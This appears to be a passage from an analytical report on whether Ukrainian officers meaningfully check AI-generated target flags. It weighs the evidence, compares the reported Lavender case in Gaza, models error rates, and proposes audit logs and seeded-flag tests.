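Clicking on a flag is never an independent check, and looking at it counts as one only if the person examines the image instead of reading the label. A commander who says "we check every flag" could honestly mean any of the four practices.

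### What the evidence can establish

| Evidence | The most it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Official rule | Someone is supposed to approve the strike | What that person has to look at |
| Released strike video | A flag was on the screen and someone clicked | Whether anyone studied the image or asked another crew |
| Delta record | A click, with a name and time; sometimes a look or a comparison | What happened to flags that nobody published |
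| Reporters in a command post | Any of the four, in the cases they watched | How typical those cases were |
| Interviews with crews | What crews remember or say they do | How often they do it |
| Test with known false flags | The share of errors that people catch | Whether they behave the same way outside the test |

The Delta record, as Andreasen describes it for the Modern War Institute, is the most promising of these. If Avengers flags a "vehicle" and the officer publishes it as "unknown", somebody almost certainly checked the flag. If the officer publishes it as "vehicle", we can't tell from the record whether anyone checked. A second crew's sighting from before the strike suggests that somebody compared the reports, as long as that crew saw the object for itself.

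Andreasen also mentions an intelligence cell called 2IIC, which supports the Unmanned Systems Forces and may review the same object. But the local commander can attack without waiting for that review, so a correction from 2IIC could arrive after the strike.

Released strike videos are the most plentiful evidence and probably the most misleading, because units choose which ones to publish. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine* calls the general problem "visibility bias", meaning that so much footage is available that people generalise from exceptional cases. If a unit carried out 1,000 strikes, 100 of them on wrecks, decoys or empty ground, and published 5 percent of the good strikes and none of the bad ones, the public would see 45 videos and no mistakes. If only 10 of the strikes had been bad, the public would see about 50 videos and still no mistakes.

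Some strikes leave no usable video. Dmytro Vovchuk, chief operating officer of the drone software company NORDA Dynamics, told Reuters in a 2024 article carried by The Christian Science Monitor that crews couldn't always confirm strikes visually because of heavy electronic warfare around valuable targets. Jamming also makes it harder to check a target beforehand, so the strikes with the weakest checks may be underrepresented in published videos.

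Strike videos also leave out every flag that operators rejected, since a rejected flag produces no strike to film.

### Does volume turn approval into rubber-stamping?

The Cipher Brief bases its warning about rubber-stamping on the number of flags and the speed of strikes, and asks at what point human validation becomes "a fiction".

The article presents careless approval of flags in Ukraine as a question in one place and as a growing risk in another. It cites no analyst who admits to approving flags unseen, no approval rate and no strike that went wrong this way. Yet it concludes that Ukraine provides "empirical evidence" that the loss of human oversight is "a systemic reality of modern combat, not a hypothetical risk". The clearest evidence for that is the Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. Because its designers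 removed the approval on purpose, the Octopus is weak evidence of whether an officer who still has to approve flags is doing so carelessly.

A large weekly total is also not enough to support the volume argument. The Avengers count dates from 2024, and the number of flags has probably grown a lot since. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* reports more than 75,000 video streams a day. (This is hard to square with the roughly 100,000 a month that the ministry has reported elsewhere, unless the two figures count different things.) In 2024 and 2025 there was very roughly one detection per stream. At that rate, 75,000 streams would produce 75,000 flags a day. Checking each for ten seconds would take about 208 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, which is not much work when spread over several hundred drone units.

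But an assault could bring forty flags to one command post in five minutes. With two people on duty, that leaves 15 seconds of one person's time for each flag, and both are also directing drones. The argument is therefore much stronger for an assault than for the whole force over a week.

Some evidence also suggests that people filter what the software gives them. Andreasen describes operators who classify an object only as far as the picture supports, and Volkov says his operators double-check. Neither counts how often this happens, but both at least describe Ukrainian practice, which the rubber-stamping argument does not.

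A shortage of drones also limits which flags lead to strikes, since a unit can't attack everything on the map. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, troops add more than 8 million objects to Delta's map a month, and in June 2026 they logged 200,218 drone strikes, or about one strike for every 40 new objects. The ratio suggests that crews have to choose what to attack, but it isn't a rejection rate, because most of those objects probably aren't flags and many may not be targets. Andreasen notes that a commander can ask how current a sighting is before committing a scarce weapon to it.

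Choosing which flags to strike doesn't confirm that they are real, though. If 200 of 1,000 flags are false and a unit has 300 drones, picking targets at random would still send about 60 drones at false ones. That is fewer than the 200 it would send by striking every flag, but the error rate is still 20 percent. Crews should do better if they pick the clearest images. They could do worse if they pick the most valuable-looking targets, because the Russians build decoys of rocket launchers and air defence systems, not of ordinary vans.

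In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, calls the human-in-the-loop idea "a nonsensical argument", arguing that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. He says everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the AI and is right, but nothing changes when an operator disagrees and turns out to be right.

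Hoskins's argument seems about right for an officer in a command post, whose correct rejection probably goes unnoticed. It fits an attack crew less well, because when a crew with two drones left recognises that a target is already a wreck, everyone in the dugout knows it has saved a drone. Hoskins also gives no figures for how often operators give in to the incentive he describes.

### The Lavender dispute

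The Cipher Brief adds that rubber-stamping "has already been observed" in Gaza. The most detailed such claim is about Lavender, an Israeli system that scored Palestinians on how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

The claim became public in April 2024, when the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six anonymous intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Guardian, which had received the accounts in advance, reported them the same day. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The officers said the main check in the early weeks of the Gaza war was whether the person was a man. They also said the army had approved this use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding about 90 percent correct.

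The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers described a much more cursory check. Both accounts could be true, since the officers were describing what people did and the military was describing what its rules required.

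In a footnote, *What is Human in Judgment?* calls the early reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect", citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 article in The Washington Post. It attributes the outcome instead to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. The two explanations could both be true, since a commander who accepts that one name in ten is wrong has little reason to give officers more than a few seconds per name. Dwoskin also reported that at the start of the war the army reduced the human intelligence required to back up a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. That weakened the check but still required comparing the prediction with other evidence.

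Nobody has published logs of how long the officers spent. The 20-second figure comes from one person's memory of his own work, and the military has an obvious interest in denying it. It would be fairer to describe the figure as "reported by several officers and denied by the army" than as "observed".

The 20-second figure doesn't carry over to Ukraine in any case. Lavender used data about people, such as their contacts, and nobody can verify in 20 seconds that a man belongs to an armed group. Twenty seconds is plenty of time to recognize a tank. It may be too short to tell whether a man in a tree line is Russian, and if the picture is blurred, looking longer may not help. How the Gaza claim became public is a more useful comparison. Insiders disclosed it, and no comparable group of Ukrainian analysts seems to have come forward. That could mean they have little to disclose, or that soldiers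 defending their own country are reluctant to talk.

### Why a checking rate wouldn't be enough

Even a reliable figure for the share of flags that people check would say little by itself. Let N be the number of flags that a unit acts on unless someone rejects them, f the share that are false, c the share that people check, and d the probability that a check catches an error. The number of false flags that the unit acts on is

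N × f × (1 − c × d).

Of N flags, a share f are false, which gives N × f false flags. People check a share c of these and catch a share d of the ones they check, which removes a share c × d of the false flags. The table uses 1,000 flags, of which 200 are false. All the figures are invented.

| What the unit does | c | d | False flags acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 0 | – | 200 |
| Clicks on every flag after a glance | 1 | 0.2 | 160 |
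| Examines a quarter of its flags properly | 0.25 | 0.8 | 160 |
| Examines nine in ten properly | 0.9 | 0.8 | 56 |

A unit that only glances at each flag could truthfully report that it checks 100 percent of them. But it would make as many mistakes as a unit that properly examined one flag in four, and nearly three times as many as the unit that skipped a tenth of its flags.

The reported Lavender figures also fit the formula. If 100 of 1,000 names were wrong and officers checked only that each person was a man, they would catch only the women among the 100. If five were women, c × d would be 0.05, and 95 wrong names would remain even though officers had checked every name.

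The formula assumes that people are as likely to check a true flag as a false one. If officers focus on odd-looking flags, they might check only 300 of the 1,000, but those 300 could include 180 of the 200 false ones. The checking rate for false flags, c, is then 0.9, and 56 false flags remain. I think this is the best reason not to demand a high checking rate for its own sake, but it applies only if false flags tend to look odd.

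Two people checking the same flags don't necessarily catch twice as many errors as one. Suppose a duty officer and a pilot would each catch half of 200 false flags. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 50 false flags get past both. If the same misleading labels cause them to miss the same flags, 100 get past both.

The formula leaves out the real targets lost when people wrongly reject true flags. If they reject 5 percent of the true flags they examine, a unit that examines nine in ten of its 800 true flags loses 36 real targets (800 × 0.9 × 0.05) while avoiding 144 strikes on false targets.

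### What a 98 percent approval rate would mean

Suppose that the ministry announced tomorrow that officers approve 98 percent of flags. Out of 1,000 flags, they would have rejected 20.

The approval rate would be alarming if 20 percent of the flags were false. Even if all 20 rejections were correct, officers would have approved 180 of the 200 false flags. If only 1 percent were false, officers could have caught all 10 false flags and also rejected 10 good ones, or at worst approved all 10 false ones. Those approvals could still do harm, since each flag could be a civilian car, but the approval rate alone wouldn't suggest carelessness.

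The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy workload as a warning. Such rates are a sensible reason to look more closely, but they would often rise during heavy fighting even if officers stayed just as careful, because a larger share of flags is correct when more vehicles are present.

Suppose an officer always catches 80 percent of false flags and never rejects a true one. In a quiet wood where 22 percent of flags are true, this officer approves about 38 percent (0.22 + 0.78 × 0.2). On a busy road where 78 percent are true, the same officer approves about 82 percent. Someone who saw only the approval rates might conclude that the officer had stopped checking.

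### Records that would settle it

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine probably already has some of the necessary data. Andreasen mentions individual logins and says public descriptions of Delta include auditability. The ministry says that since early 2026, a Delta module called Mission Control has replaced two paper reporting forms and recorded drone missions for every level of command from the company to the General Staff. It doesn't say whether any part of Delta keeps the flags that people reject, which are needed to calculate an override rate.

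The simplest log would record when a flag appears, when someone opens the video and when that person decides. If officers typically accepted "person" flags in under a second, they could hardly have examined the image. A long delay is weaker evidence of a careful check, because the officer may have been on the radio. Recording whether the officer zoomed in, opened the object's history or messaged the crew would also help, since those actions are evidence that the officer examined the image or compared it with other information.

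An override log should show how often the same officer overrides flags in quiet and busy hours, on the same stretch of front and with similar confidence scores. If overrides fell by half when flags came four times as fast, and a later review found that the share of false flags hadn't changed, that would be good evidence of rubber-stamping. It would also show roughly how many flags an hour an officer can handle before rubber-stamping starts.

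Seeding false flags would be the most direct test. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A Ukrainian version could draw a box around a puddle or a known wreck and record whether the officer accepts the flag. The share of seeded flags that officers reject is c × d, so an auditor could use it directly in the formula without measuring c and d separately. If officers accepted 20 out of 100 seeded flags, the true acceptance rate would probably be between about 13 and 29 percent.

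A seeded flag could start a real strike, so the software would have to withdraw it as soon as someone accepted it, before a marker reached the shared map. I expect commanders would insist on recorded footage at first. The seeds should also be rare, because officers who expect tests will check more carefully than usual. They should look like the software's ordinary mistakes, since obvious fakes would be easy to catch and would overstate how well officers check.

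Reviewers could estimate the remaining quantity, f (the share of flags that are false), from a random sample of flags that includes rejected ones. They would check each flag against later footage and other intelligence, without seeing how the software or the officer had labelled the object.

Reviewing strikes afterwards would show how many mistakes were not caught beforehand. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says Delta collected 820,000 reports on the results of engagements over the past year, almost 240,000 of them concerning personnel. Reviewers could check a random sample instead of every report. If about 10 percent of strikes hit something other than a valid target, a sample of 400 from June's 200,218 would estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points. The sample would have to come from all strikes, not only those that earned points.

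Jamming would leave gaps in the record, which reviewers can sometimes fill by sending another drone. This reportedly happened after the "Terminator" test in 2024. The test drones sent back no video, so operators flew others into the area and found that the first group had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck, the engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said in remarks quoted by UNITED24 Media.

### What international texts ask for

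The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is one of two international texts that address automation bias by name. It isn't legally binding, but it calls on states to train people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias", as quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?*.

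Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024. Ukraine is probably one of them, given how closely it works with the United States, but the paper doesn't list them. Endorsing the declaration would only be a promise to follow it. A course in which analysts practise on false flags, for example, would be evidence that Ukraine does so, but the ministry's announcements about Avengers, Delta and AI-equipped drones don't describe one.

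The other text is a draft from a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's Dutch chair has developed it since 2024, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Under the May 2025 version, states were to take measures "to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This goes further than the declaration's call for training, because a state can't detect automation bias without some record of what people accepted and what was really there.

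States agreed on a final text on 5 September 2026, after the United States and Russia had weakened it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text still affirms the need for human control and judgment, but no longer refers to reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability would have been the most natural basis for demanding logs. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the two countries also forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Human Rights Watch doesn't list the automation-bias clause among the cuts, so the clause may have survived, but its absence from a summary is weak evidence.

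Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the agreed text isn't binding. The convention's members, including Ukraine, adopted it by consensus, so Ukraine at least didn't block it. But the text concerns weapons that identify and engage targets themselves. Avengers only proposes targets to an officer, so even a binding treaty with the same scope might not cover most of the flags in a Ukrainian command post.

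In Ukraine, the ministry's rules require people to verify targets, but the country has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, according to UNITED24 Media. Neither international clause on automation bias calls for governments to publish how often their soldiers reject the software's proposals.
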